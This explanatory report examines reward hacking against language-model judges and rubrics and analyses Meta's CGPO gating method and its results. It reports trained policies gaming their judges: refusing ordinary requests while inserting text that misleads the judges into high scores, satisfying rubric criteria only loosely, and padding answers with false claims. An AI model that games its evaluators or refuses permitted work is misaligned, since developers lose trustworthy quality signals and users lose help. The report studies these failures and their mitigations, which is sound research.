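With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the gold judge's scores kept rising. This had little to do with the judges' accuracy on a fixed test, as the table shows. Agreement with the gold judge is scaled so that 0 is chance and 100 is perfect.

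| Judge used in training | Agreement with gold judge | Policies' final gold scores |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, non-reasoning | 87.8 | Low |
| 14B, non-reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Low |
| 8B, reasoning, not trained on the gold judge's reasoning | 86.0 | Low |
| 4B, reasoning | 85.9 | High |
| 8B, reasoning | 89.3 | High |

The third and fourth judges agreed with the gold judge almost equally often, yet training against them gave opposite results. The gold judge also wrote the rubrics in the second row, which improved the judge's agreement but did not stop the hacking. Malik and colleagues found a similarly weak link between reward models' benchmark scores and the quality of policies trained against them, so a static test seems to be a poor predictor of how well a judge will work in training.

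Liu and colleagues also trained versions of the 8B judge that reasoned for an average of 43, 200 or 982 tokens. Policies trained with the judge that reasoned least showed more reward hacking than those trained with the 200-token judge, and the 982-token judge gave the best results on average.

### What the high scores meant

The gold scores of policies trained on reasoning judges improved slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then rose sharply. Liu and colleagues read more than 100 outputs from the Llama policy trained with the 4B judge and found that the policy had begun refusing ordinary requests and adding text that misled the judge into rating the refusals highly. They rewrote the gold judge's prompt several times to target this pattern, but the gold judge still gave the outputs high scores.

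The trick also worked on a judge not used in the training. Arena-Hard-V2 is a public benchmark on which GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model. The Llama policy scored 89.6% on its creative writing prompts, above Gemini 2.5 at 85.2% and close to OpenAI's o3 at 92.4%, but only 39.1% on its hard prompts. A second Llama policy, which also relied on misleading text, was trained with an 8B reasoning judge that compared pairs of answers. It scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts, where o3 scored 86.8%.

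So the reasoning judges did not usefully prevent reward hacking. The policies went from exploiting only the small judge to exploiting both it and the gold judge. One likely reason is that the small judges had learned to imitate the gold judge's reasoning, including its weaknesses. That cannot be the whole explanation, because GPT-4.1 was fooled as well. Different judges evidently make some of the same mistakes, which limits how much a developer can gain by adding more judges.

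The result may not carry over to every policy. The two policies trained from Qwen models did not do as well on Arena-Hard, which Liu and colleagues attribute to differences between the starting models. The experiment also relied on a single overall score, with no separate checks. A refusal detector like Meta's might have caught the first Llama policy, whose outputs were refusals, but the experiment did not include one, and text that misleads a large judge could also mislead a small classifier. Liu and colleagues recommend training judges on misleading outputs, updating their prompts and using several judges together.

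Liu and colleagues found the failure only because they read the outputs, so other studies that measure quality with a strong language model could miss the same kind of failure.

### How policies exploit rubrics

Mahmoud and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI, guarded against this by using three reference judges from different companies: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. They trained Qwen 2.5 7B on medical and science questions with rubrics, using either a weak or a strong judge.

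The weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the majority of the panel on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The strong judge, gpt-oss-120b, agreed on 92% of both. GPT-4o-mini's mistakes were mostly lenient, especially in science, where it wrongly passed 20% of all criteria and wrongly failed 4%. A third candidate, Qwen3-30B-A3B, was much worse, wrongly passing 37% of medical criteria and wrongly failing 1%.

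Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues identified the criteria that an answer had newly satisfied according to the training judge. They measured hacking as the share of these criteria, by weight, that all three reference judges rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science, so most of the apparent progress was false by the end. With the strong judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science.

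Part of the rise under the weak judge may come from the judge's random mistakes rather than from the policy exploiting it. Once a policy stops improving, fewer of its new passes are genuine, so a steady rate of random mistakes makes up a larger share of them. But the policy also got worse on HealthBench, a separate set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. Its score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The policy trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end.

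Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 explain each of 53,447 wrong passes and sorted the explanations into three groups:

- Partial matches (36%). The criterion asked for several things and the answer had only some of them.
- Unstated content (35%). The judge gave credit for something the answer only implied, or for a claim without its required explanation.
- Loose matches (29%). The answer mentioned a related idea or the right general topic, but did not make the specific point.

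The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the different kinds occurred in almost the same proportions. All of them are failures to apply a criterion strictly. In a third of the cases, the criterion asked for two things and the answer supplied only one. Splitting such criteria in two might help, although Mahmoud and colleagues did not try it.

Even if a judge applied every criterion correctly, the rubric could still omit things that matter. Mahmoud and colleagues asked the reference judges to compare the original model with the medical policy trained using the strong judge. The judges preferred the trained policy on 86% of prompts when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original model on 78% when they judged overall quality without rubrics.

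The trained policy's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness on a seven-point scale, but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. The rubrics help explain this, since about 90% of their weight was on what an answer should include and less than 9% was on being correct or avoiding faults. The policy learned to write longer answers with more claims, some of them false.

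Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence for this explanation is a correlation, and they ran each training set-up only once. The reference judges are also language models, though they agreed with medical and science experts about as much as the experts agreed with one another. Still, the same judges gave both sets of verdicts on the same answers, so the difference is hard to attribute to a weak judge.

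### What mitigations achieve

Using a better judge produced the clearest improvement in these experiments. Mahmoud and colleagues found that the strong judge roughly halved the loss in overall quality in medicine and cut it by about four fifths in science. When developers cannot afford to run a strong judge on every answer, they can try to make a weak one harder to exploit.

Yang and colleagues, also at Scale AI, do this by dropping a random 30% or 50% of the rubric's criteria at each training step and calculating the reward from the rest. They score all answers to the same prompt on the same criteria, so the scores remain comparable. This is meant to reduce what a policy gains from a trick that satisfies one criterion, such as opening every answer with a tidy summary, since that criterion does not always count.

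GPT-4o-mini judged Qwen3 models during training, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked the results on separate benchmarks. Without dropout, Claude's score for the 8-billion-parameter model's medical answers peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score for the same answers rose to 72%. In science, Claude's score fell from 67.5% to about 46% by step 600.

The table gives Claude's scores for the 8-billion-parameter model. The late scores are averages over steps 400 to 600.

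| Criteria dropped | Medical: peak | Medical: late | Science: peak | Science: late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout reduced the decline but did not stop it. With half the criteria dropped, the science score fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without dropout. Results for smaller models were mostly positive but uneven. The largest medical gain was 3.0 points, for the 4-billion-parameter model, while the 1.7-billion-parameter model gained nothing in medicine with 50% dropout.

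Rubrics often contain near-duplicate criteria, which weaken the method. If three criteria reward the same thing and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, all three are dropped only 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore tried grouping similar criteria and dropping each group as a unit, which improved the scores further.

Another approach is to add criteria that penalise known tricks. According to Mahmoud and colleagues, an instruction-following project from 2025 did this after its models began adding long assessments of their own work to get higher scores from the judge. But someone has to notice the trick first. Liu and colleagues had also written rules against misleading outputs into their judge's prompt before the main experiment, and the policy still got past them. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) plants known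 biases in a judge so that researchers can study how policies come to exploit them and test an automatic detector.

Stopping training at the right time would have helped more than dropout in Yang's experiments. The science model without dropout peaked at 67.5%, ten points above the best dropout run's average late in training. Knowing when to stop is hard because the training judge's score keeps rising and frequent checks by a stronger judge are expensive.

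Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs no other judge. They show the policy the rubric, have it write answers, and compare the probability it assigns to those answers with and without the rubric. As training succeeds, the two probabilities move closer together because the policy learns to write without the rubric what it would write with it. In all four main runs, this measure correlated with the reference judges' rubric scores at 0.91 to 0.97 and peaked within 100 steps of them. A developer can therefore use it to detect when a policy has stopped getting better at meeting the rubric, but not to find what the rubric leaves out, since both the measure and the judges' scores take the rubric as the standard.

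## How judges gate the reward in CGPO

In CGPO, an answer's reward depends on the reward model's score if the answer passes every judge for its task, and is zero if it fails any of them. The score still determines which passing answers the policy should prefer, but a high score can no longer make up for a wrong result or an unsafe passage.

### One training step

The policy learns from answers it has just written, not from a stored collection. For a single task, each step of CGPO goes as follows:

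1. Draw a batch of prompts from the task's prompt set.
2. Have the current policy write K answers to each prompt.
3. Run all of the task's judges on every answer. Each judge returns 1 for a pass or 0 for a fail.
4. Put the answers that passed every judge in one group and all the others in a second group.
5. Score the answers with the reward model and update the policy, using the scores and the two groups.

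The next step starts with fresh answers from the updated policy.

Xu and colleagues' pseudocode for the fourth step joins the verdicts with a logical OR. Read literally, this would let an answer through if it satisfied just one judge. In their text, a single violation is clearly enough to fail an answer, so the OR is probably a slip. A later implementation in TRL, Hugging Face's open-source training library, follows the text. TRL's documentation page *Judges* describes a version of the mixture of judges called AllTrueJudge, which returns 1 only if every judge returns 1. It returns −1 if a judge breaks down, for instance because a language model gave an invalid reply, and the developer has to decide what to do with those answers.

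When an answer must pass every judge, adding a judge can catch more bad answers, but it can also reject good ones that the other judges accepted. For example, if three judges each wrongly fail 5% of good answers, independently of one another, a good answer passes all three only about 86% of the time.

### The constrained problem

Formally, CGPO starts from a maximisation problem with two conditions. For prompts s and answers a:

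maximise the average of r(s, a)

subject to (s, a) ∈ Σ and KL(policy, starting model) ≤ KLmax

Here r is the reward model's score, and Σ is the set of prompt-answer pairs that satisfy every constraint. If the constraints are a correct final result and a required format, Σ contains only pairs whose answers meet both. KLmax is the limit on how far the policy may move from its starting model.

Xu and colleagues want the policy's answers to adhere strictly to the constraints, so the probability that an answer is in Σ should be 1. A later paper, *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Spontaneous Self-Correction* (2025), restates the problem but requires only that this probability be greater than 0. Almost any policy would meet that condition, because one passing answer in a million would be enough.

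The algorithm does not enforce the first condition directly. It multiplies the reward by an indicator that equals 1 inside Σ and 0 outside it, then maximises the average of the product:

average of R_calib(s, a) × 1[(s, a) ∈ Σ]

R_calib is a rescaled version of the reward model's score that always lies between 0 and 1.

The gate gives failing answers zero reward, but the algorithm can still favor a policy that sometimes fails. Suppose one policy passes the judges 90% of the time and its passing answers have an average reward of 0.90. Its average over all answers is 0.81. If another policy always passes but has an average reward of 0.75, the algorithm favors the first policy, even though it fails 10% of the time.

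### Calibrating the score

To make scores comparable across prompts, CGPO attaches a baseline answer to every prompt and measures new answers against it:

R_calib(s, a) = sigmoid(r(s, a) − r(s, baseline answer))

This is the Bradley-Terry formula again, so the result is the reward model's estimated probability that the new answer beats the baseline. An answer that scores the same as the baseline gets 0.5.

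The baseline can be the stored model answer for prompts from a supervised fine-tuning set, or the preferred answer for prompts from preference data. For other prompts, the starting model generates a baseline before reinforcement learning begins.

The subtraction cancels any constant that the reward model adds to all its scores on a prompt. For example, Meta's wrong maths solution scored 4.75 and the program scored 1.8. If their baselines scored 4.00 and 1.00 respectively, the calibrated rewards would be 0.68 and 0.69.

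Xu and colleagues say that calibrated rewards can be meaningfully compared across prompts, relative to the policy that wrote the baselines. CGPO allows the baseline to be either an expert's solution or the starting model's first attempt, and a reward of 0.68 indicates a better answer when the baseline is the expert's.

The sigmoid also compresses high scores, so answers that score 3 and 5 points above the baseline get rewards of 0.95 and 0.99. This stops one extreme score from dominating an update, which is one of the stated aims. But once a policy has moved well past its baselines, most of its passing answers will have rewards close to 1, and the reward will do little to separate them.

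### A worked example

Calibration does not change the order of two answers to the same prompt, so when the reward model prefers the wrong answer, the gate has to correct the error. Meta's two maths solutions show how the gate works, assuming a score of 4.00 for the baseline answer.

Without the gate, the calibrated rewards are sigmoid(0.75) = 0.679 for the wrong solution and sigmoid(0.59) = 0.643 for the right one. If these are the only two answers in the batch, the mean is 0.661. CGPO's policy-gradient optimiser subtracts the mean from each reward to get the advantage, so training slightly favours the wrong solution.

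With the gate, the maths judge fails the wrong solution, so that solution's reward drops to 0. This lowers the mean reward to 0.322 and changes the signs of the advantages.

| Solution | Score | Calibrated reward | Advantage without gate | Gated reward | Advantage with gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong (15) | 4.75 | 0.679 | +0.018 | 0 | −0.322 |
| Right (−15) | 4.59 | 0.643 | −0.018 | 0.643 | +0.322 |

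The push towards the right solution is now about 18 times as strong as the earlier push towards the wrong one, because the judge distinguished between two solutions that the reward model scored almost equally.

A response can pass every judge and still have a negative advantage. Suppose the batch also contains a second correct solution, but it is so untidy that the reward model scores it only 1.00. Its calibrated reward is sigmoid(−3.00), or 0.047. The mean of the three gated rewards is 0.230, so the untidy solution has an advantage of −0.183 and the wrong one −0.230. Training would lower the probability of the untidy correct solution almost as strongly as that of the wrong one. The gate removes the reward for wrong answers, but the size of the reward for answers that pass still depends on the reward model's score.

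### The limit on divergence

CGPO's policy-gradient optimiser applies the limit on KL divergence by multiplying the gated reward by another factor:

max(1 − log-ratio/KLmax, 0)

As in the KL penalty, the log-ratio compares the policy's probability for the answer with the starting model's. If KLmax is 10 and the correct maths solution has a log-ratio of 3, the factor is 0.7 and the reward falls from 0.643 to 0.450. Once the log-ratio reaches 10, the factor is 0 and a correct answer gets no more reward than a wrong one.

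The usual KL penalty is subtracted from the reward, which, combined with a gate, could leave a correct solution with a lower reward than a wrong one. Suppose the correct solution has a log-ratio of 8 and the penalty is 0.1 times the log-ratio. The correct solution would get 0.643 − 0.8 = −0.157, while a wrong solution whose probability had not changed would get 0. CGPO avoids this by applying the penalty through multiplication, so a failed answer stays at exactly 0 and a passing answer never goes below 0. In this example, the correct solution would get 0.2 × 0.643, or 0.129.

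The log-ratio covers the whole answer, so long answers use up the allowance faster. If tokens become 2% more probable on average, a 500-token answer reaches a log-ratio of about 10, while a 50-token answer reaches only about 1. The factor can also exceed 1. A passing answer with a log-ratio of −2 has become less likely than it was at the start, so its reward goes up by 20%, which helps make the answer more likely again.

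The factor is more like a strong deterrent than the strict bound on overall divergence that Xu and colleagues describe, because nothing in the formula stops a single update from carrying an answer past the limit. The next time the policy generates that answer, it receives no reward, and its advantage is negative if other answers in the batch receive some.

### Three optimisers

The gate can work with different training algorithms, and Xu and colleagues built three. They differ mainly in what they do with failed answers.

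Calibrated regularized policy gradient (CRPG), the method in the worked example, uses every answer in the batch. Each answer's advantage is its gated reward, including the KL factor, minus the batch mean, and the update raises or lowers the answer's probability in proportion to that advantage. Failed answers have a reward of 0, so their advantage is normally negative. CRPG needs no value model, unlike PPO. It also differs from GRPO, which takes the mean over the answers to one prompt and divides by the standard deviation, while CRPG takes the mean over the whole batch and skips the division.

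CODPO (constrained online direct preference optimization) builds one pair of answers per prompt and applies a DPO loss to it. The preferred answer is the highest-scoring one that passed the judges, and the rejected answer is the lowest-scoring one that failed. If no answer failed, CODPO uses the lowest-scoring answer as the rejected one. If no answer passed, it skips the prompt. The loss has an extra term that directly raises the probability of the preferred answer. Ordinary DPO only widens the gap between the two answers' probabilities, so the preferred answer can become less likely as long as the rejected one's probability falls faster.

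CRRAFT (calibrated regularized reward ranking finetuning) extends an earlier method called RAFT, in which a model writes several answers to a prompt and then trains to imitate the one with the highest score. CRRAFT first discards every answer that failed a judge or exceeded the KL limit. It then trains the model to imitate the highest-scoring remaining answer, with a weight equal to that answer's calibrated reward. If no answers remain, the model imitates the baseline answer, provided that it satisfies all the constraints. Otherwise, CRRAFT skips the prompt.

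The next table adds two invented answers to Meta's pair and keeps the baseline at 4.00. The calculations assume that every answer still has its original probability and, for CRPG, that these four answers are the whole batch.

| Answer | Score | Verdict | CRPG advantage | Role in CODPO | Role in CRRAFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, tidy | 4.59 | Pass | +0.345 | Preferred | Imitated, weight 0.643 |
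| Right, less tidy | 4.20 | Pass | +0.252 | Unused | Unused |
| Wrong, convincing | 4.75 | Fail | −0.298 | Unused | Unused |
| Wrong, garbled | 2.00 | Fail | −0.298 | Rejected | Unused |

Only CRPG trains the policy against wrong answers that score highly, which are the ones that exploit the reward model. CODPO uses the lowest-scoring failed answer as its negative example, so it tends to train against mistakes that the reward model already scores low. Using the highest-scoring failure would target reward hacking more directly. CRRAFT only avoids imitating the high-scoring wrong answer, though that answer may still become less likely as the policy learns to write the correct one.

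All three optimisers are vulnerable to a judge that wrongly passes an answer. If the maths judge passed the convincing wrong solution, CODPO would select it as the preferred answer and CRRAFT would imitate it, because the reward model gives it the highest score. CRPG would give it the largest advantage, +0.211, compared with +0.175 for the tidy correct solution. But CRPG would still learn from both correct solutions, whereas the other two methods would put all their positive weight on the wrong one.

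### The convergence theorem

Xu and colleagues support CRPG with a theorem about its long-run behaviour. The theorem assumes that the best policy for the gated objective satisfies every constraint with probability 1. After t updates, it then bounds two quantities:

- the gap between the policy's average gated reward and that of the best policy that satisfies all the constraints;
- the probability that the policy's answer violates a constraint.

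Both are at most O(1/poly(t)), meaning that they shrink towards zero at least as fast as some constant divided by a polynomial in t.

The assumption deals with the policy that fails a tenth of the time by ruling out cases where the highest gated reward comes from a policy that sometimes fails. It would hold if every prompt had at least one passing answer and the policy could learn its answers to each prompt independently. Any passing answer has a reward above 0, so moving probability from failures to passing answers would always raise the gated reward. But a real language model uses the same weights for all prompts, and a change that raises the reward on most of them may cause failures on a few, so the assumption is not guaranteed to hold.

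The theorem also relies on "a few mild assumptions" that the paper does not list, and the paper gives no proof. The theorem does not specify the polynomial or the constants, so nobody can use it to predict how many violations will remain after a given number of updates. It applies to the basic CRPG update, without the KL factor, and does not cover CODPO, CRRAFT or the combination of several tasks.

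Judge errors are a more serious limitation. The theorem assumes Σ is known, but in practice Σ is whatever the judges accept. If the unit tests for a coding exercise miss a bug, buggy programs that pass them count as satisfying the constraint, and the policy can converge on those programs without any recorded violations. The theorem is about optimisation, so it doesn't protect against the kind of misleading text that Liu and colleagues' policies learned to write for their judges.

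### Several tasks at once

To train on many tasks, CGPO first divides the prompts into non-overlapping categories. Developers can sort the prompts while collecting the data, or have a language model sort them using definitions of the categories. Meta used five tasks, including one for requests with harmful intent.

Each task has its own prompts, reward model, judges, batch size, KL limit and number of answers per prompt, and can also have its own optimiser. Xu and colleagues chose looser KL limits and more answers per prompt for instruction-following, maths and code than for general chat. A looser limit gives the policy more freedom to change, and the judges for these three tasks are precise enough to catch bad changes more reliably than the judges for general chat. The extra answers are useful because finding a correct one may take many attempts.

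At every step, CGPO goes through the tasks in turn, runs the single-task procedure on each and stores the resulting gradient, the direction in which that task would move the policy's weights. It then makes one update with the weighted sum:

new weights = old weights + step size × Σ (task weight × task gradient)

In this formula, Σ is the ordinary symbol for a sum over tasks.

This arrangement prevents a high helpfulness score from outweighing a low safety score on dangerous requests, which can happen with fixed reward weights. These requests belong to the harmful-intent task, where only the safety reward model scores the answer and the safety judge can reduce the reward to zero.

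The improvement comes from separating the prompts, not from adding gradients instead of rewards. If two reward models score the same answers, the weighted sum of their policy gradients equals the policy gradient of the weighted sum of their rewards, because differentiation is linear. Adding gradients makes a difference only when the tasks use different prompts, judges or optimiser settings, as they do in CGPO.

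Developers still have to choose the task weights by hand, in advance. The weights now determine the trade-off between tasks in the shared parameters instead of in the score of each answer. Suppose the chat gradient would raise one of the policy's parameters by 0.5 and the safety gradient would lower it by 0.3. With equal weights of 0.5, the parameter goes up by 0.10. With weights of 0.3 for chat and 0.7 for safety, it goes down by 0.06.

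A task's influence can also change while its weight stays fixed, because CRPG's advantages are largest when the task's answers are a mix of passes and failures. If every passing answer earned 0.643, the advantages would have a typical size of 0.32 at a pass rate of 50% but only 0.14 at 95%. As the policy comes to pass a task almost every time, that task tends to have less influence on the shared parameters. This may be desirable for maths but less so for safety, where the developer may want to guard against rare failures.

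Using CGPO on five tasks means setting 20 numbers for the batch sizes, KL limits, numbers of answers and task weights, as well as choosing judges and reward models. Xu and colleagues present the method as needing no extensive tuning, but in their conclusion they suggest finding automatic ways to adapt the gradient weights, partly to reduce this work. Other constrained methods already adjust the weights on their rewards during training.

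### Near misses

A hard gate gives no credit for partial success. A program that passes nine of its ten unit tests scores zero, the same as one that does not run. The problem grows with the number of requirements. If a policy meets each of three formatting rules 80% of the time, independently, it meets all three only 51% of the time, and CGPO treats the other 49% of its answers alike, whether they break one rule or all three. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) makes the same objection to pass/fail rewards for instruction-following and proposes graded rewards.

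Graded gates are meant to keep some of this information. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons from reinforcement learning, recommends multiplying rewards for good behaviour by f × sigmoid(f), where f measures correctness. The multiplier is 0 when f is 0, as with a hard gate, but 0.31 when f is 0.5 and 0.73 when f is 1, so a partly correct answer gets part of the reward. This gate is useful mainly because the reward rises steadily as answers become more correct. One reason the paper gives for the formula is that it keeps the reward differentiable, but this matters little for a policy-gradient method such as CRPG, which never differentiates the reward.

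Softening the gate can also let reward hacking back in. *H²R* (2026) describes a reward for mathematical reasoning that combines the final result with a process score p for the working. A correct answer earns

0.6 + 0.4 × min(1, p/4)

and an incorrect one earns 0. An experiment with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math compared this hard gate with a soft gate and with no gate at all. The hacking rate is the share of incorrect answers with a process score of at least 3.

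| Gate | Accuracy | Hacking rate |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | 45.65% | 0.0% |
| Soft | 41.30% | 18.7% |
| None | 39.13% | 34.2% |

The accuracy figures are better evidence than the hacking rate, because a rate of exactly zero may simply follow from the rule that a wrong answer earns no process reward. The comparison covers only one model in one set-up, but the policy lost 4.35 points of accuracy with the soft gate, about two thirds of what it lost with no gate.

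These results do not rule out partial credit. The soft gate in *H²R* allowed process reward for answers with a wrong final result, while the gate in *What Broke & Why* gave no reward when the measured correctness was zero. Partial credit seems safer when based on something a program can verify, such as the number of unit tests passed, than when based on how good the intermediate steps look.

The formula in *H²R* also avoids a weakness in CGPO's gate, which can give a correct answer almost no reward if the reward model scores it low, as with the untidy solution whose reward was 0.047. In *H²R*, every correct answer earns at least 0.6, however poor its process score.

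### Prompts on which every answer fails

If none of the K answers to a prompt passes, they all get zero reward, and the policy cannot learn which was closest to passing. CODPO skips the prompt, and CRRAFT uses the baseline answer instead if it is valid. CRPG gives all the failed answers the same negative advantage when answers to other prompts in the batch have passed. Penalizing every attempt equally does not show the policy what to write instead, and over many samples these updates largely cancel out.

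Generating more answers per prompt makes it less likely that all of them fail. If the policy solves a problem 5% of the time, the chance that every answer fails is 66% with 8 answers but only 19% with 32. This is a good reason for Meta to generate more answers per prompt in maths and code. More answers don't help with problems that the policy never solves, and *What Broke & Why* warns that an aggressive gate on a very hard task can keep training from getting started.

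*VeriGate* (2026) modifies GRPO to handle prompts where every answer fails. When some answers to a prompt pass and others fail, it uses only the verifier's results. When all of them fail, it uses a process reward model, a learned model that scores each step of a solution. The value of a step is the sum of the scores from that step to the end. To get the step's advantage, the method subtracts the average value over all steps of all the answers, then divides the result by the standard deviation.

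Suppose one failed answer has step scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, and another has 0.2 and 0.1. The step values are 1.8, 0.9 and 0.1 for the first answer and 0.3 and 0.1 for the second. The average of all five values is 0.64, so the first two steps of the first answer have positive advantages and the other three steps have negative ones. The policy therefore learns to keep a promising start even though the solution went wrong later.

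This brings back a learned reward that the policy could exploit on the prompts where no correct answer is available for comparison. The risk is limited because training relies on the verifier again as soon as one answer passes.

### What counts as a failure

Developers also have to decide whether a failed answer should count against the policy or be left out of training. CRPG makes the policy less likely to produce failed answers, including correct solutions in the wrong format. In *Gradients Know What Outcomes Don't* (2026), a verifier decides whether an answer is correct, and correct answers earn a bonus if the update they would produce resembles the update from an expert's solution. The method excludes answers that lack the required structure from the gradient calculation, even if their results are right, so they neither earn a reward nor count as mistakes.

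The method applies a hard gate to its bonus because, as in CGPO, a wrong answer should get no reward, however closely it resembles expert work by the learned measure. The gate also saves computation, because only answers that pass the verifier need the compute-heavy comparison. CRPG could also save computation by scoring only the answers that passed, since the rest get zero. CODPO can't skip scoring the failed answers, because it uses their scores to choose the rejected one.

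### Dependence on task labels

The gate depends on sorting prompts into the right tasks. If a dangerous request is misclassified as general chat, a refusal earns zero and an answer that complies can earn a positive reward, so the gate can favor the unsafe answer. A weighted sum of helpfulness and safety scores would still give the refusal some credit.

Non-overlapping categories also work poorly for prompts that belong to more than one. A request to solve an equation and write the solution in capital letters needs both the maths judge and the formatting judge. If it counts only as maths, the policy is not penalised for omitting the capitals. Developers could instead attach judges to individual prompts, but this would require more detailed labels.

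The category labels exist only during training. After training, the model has to infer from a request's wording which standard applies, so errors in the labels can affect how it responds to similar requests.

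## What the mixture-of-judges experiment showed

Meta's 2024 experiment is good evidence that checking answers with programs helps in maths and coding. Without such checks, a policy could end up failing almost every coding test unless it first saw worked examples. The evidence for the other judges is much weaker because Xu and colleagues never tested them separately. No independent group appears to have repeated the experiment.

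### Set-up

Xu and colleagues started from the base version of Llama 3.0 70B. After supervised fine-tuning, they ran 3,000 "warm-up" steps of DPO so that the model would learn from the preference data before reinforcement learning began.

They trained three CGPO policies from this warm-up model, one with each optimiser (CRPG, CRRAFT and CODPO). All three runs used the same prompts and judges, and the same reward models for helpfulness, safety and engagement. The engagement model estimated whether a user would approve of an answer. The five tasks were general chat, instruction-following, maths and coding, engagement, and requests with harmful intent.

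There were two baselines:

- PPO also started from the warm-up model. A single reward model, trained on the merged preference data for all the tasks, scored every prompt. Like the CGPO runs, PPO took 600 steps with a batch size of 1,024.
- DPO continued from the warm-up model on the stored pairs, up to 14,000 steps.

The table gives the main results as percentages. AlpacaEval-2 measures how often GPT-4 prefers the policy's answer to its own on 805 chat prompts. Arena-Hard uses 500 harder prompts, also judged by a GPT model. IFEval checks whether answers follow format rules on 541 prompts, and MATH has 5,000 competition problems. HumanEval has 164 programming problems, which the policy attempts either with no worked examples (zero-shot) or after seeing four (four-shot). The last two rows show how often the policy gave unsafe answers to adversarial prompts and how often it refused harmless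 prompts, so lower is better for both.

| Test | Warm-up | DPO | PPO | CRPG | CRRAFT | CODPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval-2 | 13.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 25.9 | 43.2 | 18.1 |
| Arena-Hard | 18.8 | 18.3 | 24.3 | 31.2 | 36.8 | 16.8 |
| IFEval | 75 | 79 | 81 | 83 | 83 | 70 |
| MATH | 44 | 45 | 46 | 48 | 47 | 46 |
| HumanEval, zero-shot | 15 | 59 | 0.6 | 76 | 70 | 57 |
| HumanEval, four-shot | 70 | 70 | 66 | 71 | 68 | 67 |
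| Safety violations | 3 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| False refusals | 16 | 17 | 12 | 4 | 12 | 24 |

### The headline gains

According to the abstract, CGPO beat PPO by 7.4% on AlpacaEval-2, 12.5% on Arena-Hard, 5% on HumanEval, and 2% on IFEval, MATH, GSM8K (grade-school maths) and the ARC challenge (science questions). No single policy achieved all these gains. The Arena-Hard figure comes from CRRAFT, which beat PPO by only one point on MATH and two on four-shot HumanEval. The maths and HumanEval figures come from CRPG, which beat PPO by 6.9 points on Arena-Hard. CGPO allows a different optimiser for each task, so one run might combine these strengths, but Xu and colleagues report no such run.

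The abstract reports a 7.4% gain on AlpacaEval-2, which matches neither optimiser's result. CRPG scored 1.1 points higher than PPO, and CRRAFT scored 18.4 points higher. CRRAFT's score is 74% higher than PPO's, so the abstract's figure may have a misplaced decimal point, but the abstract gives all its other gains as differences in percentage points.

Several of the gains are small for the size of the test. Five points on HumanEval is about eight problems, and CRPG's lead on AlpacaEval-2 is about nine prompts. The MATH scores are rounded to whole percentages, so a two-point gain could be between just over one point and just under three. Each method has only one reported result, with no repeat runs to show how much the scores vary by chance. Only Arena-Hard has error ranges, and PPO's range (24.3 ± 1.8) is below those of CRPG (31.2 ± 2.2) and CRRAFT (36.8 ± 2.0).

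There are no human ratings to confirm the chat results, and no figures for answer length. Language-model judges can favour longer answers, so if CRRAFT's answers were longer than PPO's, the extra length could explain part of its lead.

The results contradict Xu and colleagues' further claim that CRPG and CRRAFT significantly outperform both baselines on every benchmark. On four-shot MBPP, a set of 974 simple Python exercises, CRRAFT scored 58%, below DPO at 60% and PPO at 62%. CRRAFT also trailed PPO by nine points on predicted engagement. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, both baselines and all three CGPO policies scored 75%.

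The claim that CODPO matches or beats the baselines everywhere except IFEval is also too generous. CODPO trails PPO by 6.7 points on AlpacaEval-2, 7.5 on Arena-Hard and 7 on four-shot MBPP, and it refuses twice as many harmless requests. On IFEval, it scores five points below the warm-up model.

The three CGPO policies used the same judges and reward models, but their AlpacaEval-2 scores ranged from 18.1 to 43.2. On that test, the choice of CGPO optimiser made far more difference than switching from PPO to CRPG.

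### Safety and false refusals

CRPG had a lower false refusal rate than PPO (4% versus 12%) but a higher safety violation rate (5% versus 3%). On 1,000 dangerous requests and 1,000 harmless ones, CRPG would give about 20 more unsafe answers and 80 fewer needless refusals. A developer could reasonably prefer either policy, depending on how serious the unsafe answers are.

Xu and colleagues present CRPG's false-refusal rate and CODPO's 1% violation rate as the best safety results. But CODPO refused 24% of the harmless prompts, more than any other policy, so it seems to have become more cautious in general. CRRAFT more plausibly improved on PPO, with a 2% violation rate and the same false-refusal rate as PPO. But the difference in their violation rates may be tiny before rounding, and the number of test prompts is not public.

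How CRPG computes advantages may partly explain its result. The warm-up model already avoided unsafe answers on about 97% of adversarial prompts. If it did as well on the training prompts, nearly every answer passed the safety judge, and the safety task's updates depended mostly on the safety reward model's scores. False refusals were more common, so more answers failed the false-refusal judge and were penalised. However, CODPO also trains against failed answers, and its false refusals increased.

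### PPO's collapse on coding tests

The PPO policy scored 0.6% zero-shot on HumanEval, solving one problem out of 164. On MBPP it scored 0.2% zero-shot, compared with 51% for the warm-up model. Xu and colleagues call this a severe case of reward hacking and credit the judges with preventing it in CGPO.

After seeing four worked examples, the same PPO policy solved 66% of the HumanEval problems, or about 108, and 62% of the MBPP exercises, tying CRPG for the best MBPP score in the experiment. PPO therefore had not forgotten how to program. The examples show what an answer should look like, so PPO had probably stopped presenting its code in a form that the test could run. For instance, it might have described the solution in words or mixed the code with other text. Xu and colleagues did not print any of the failed answers or rescore them with a more tolerant program, so this explanation is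 untested.

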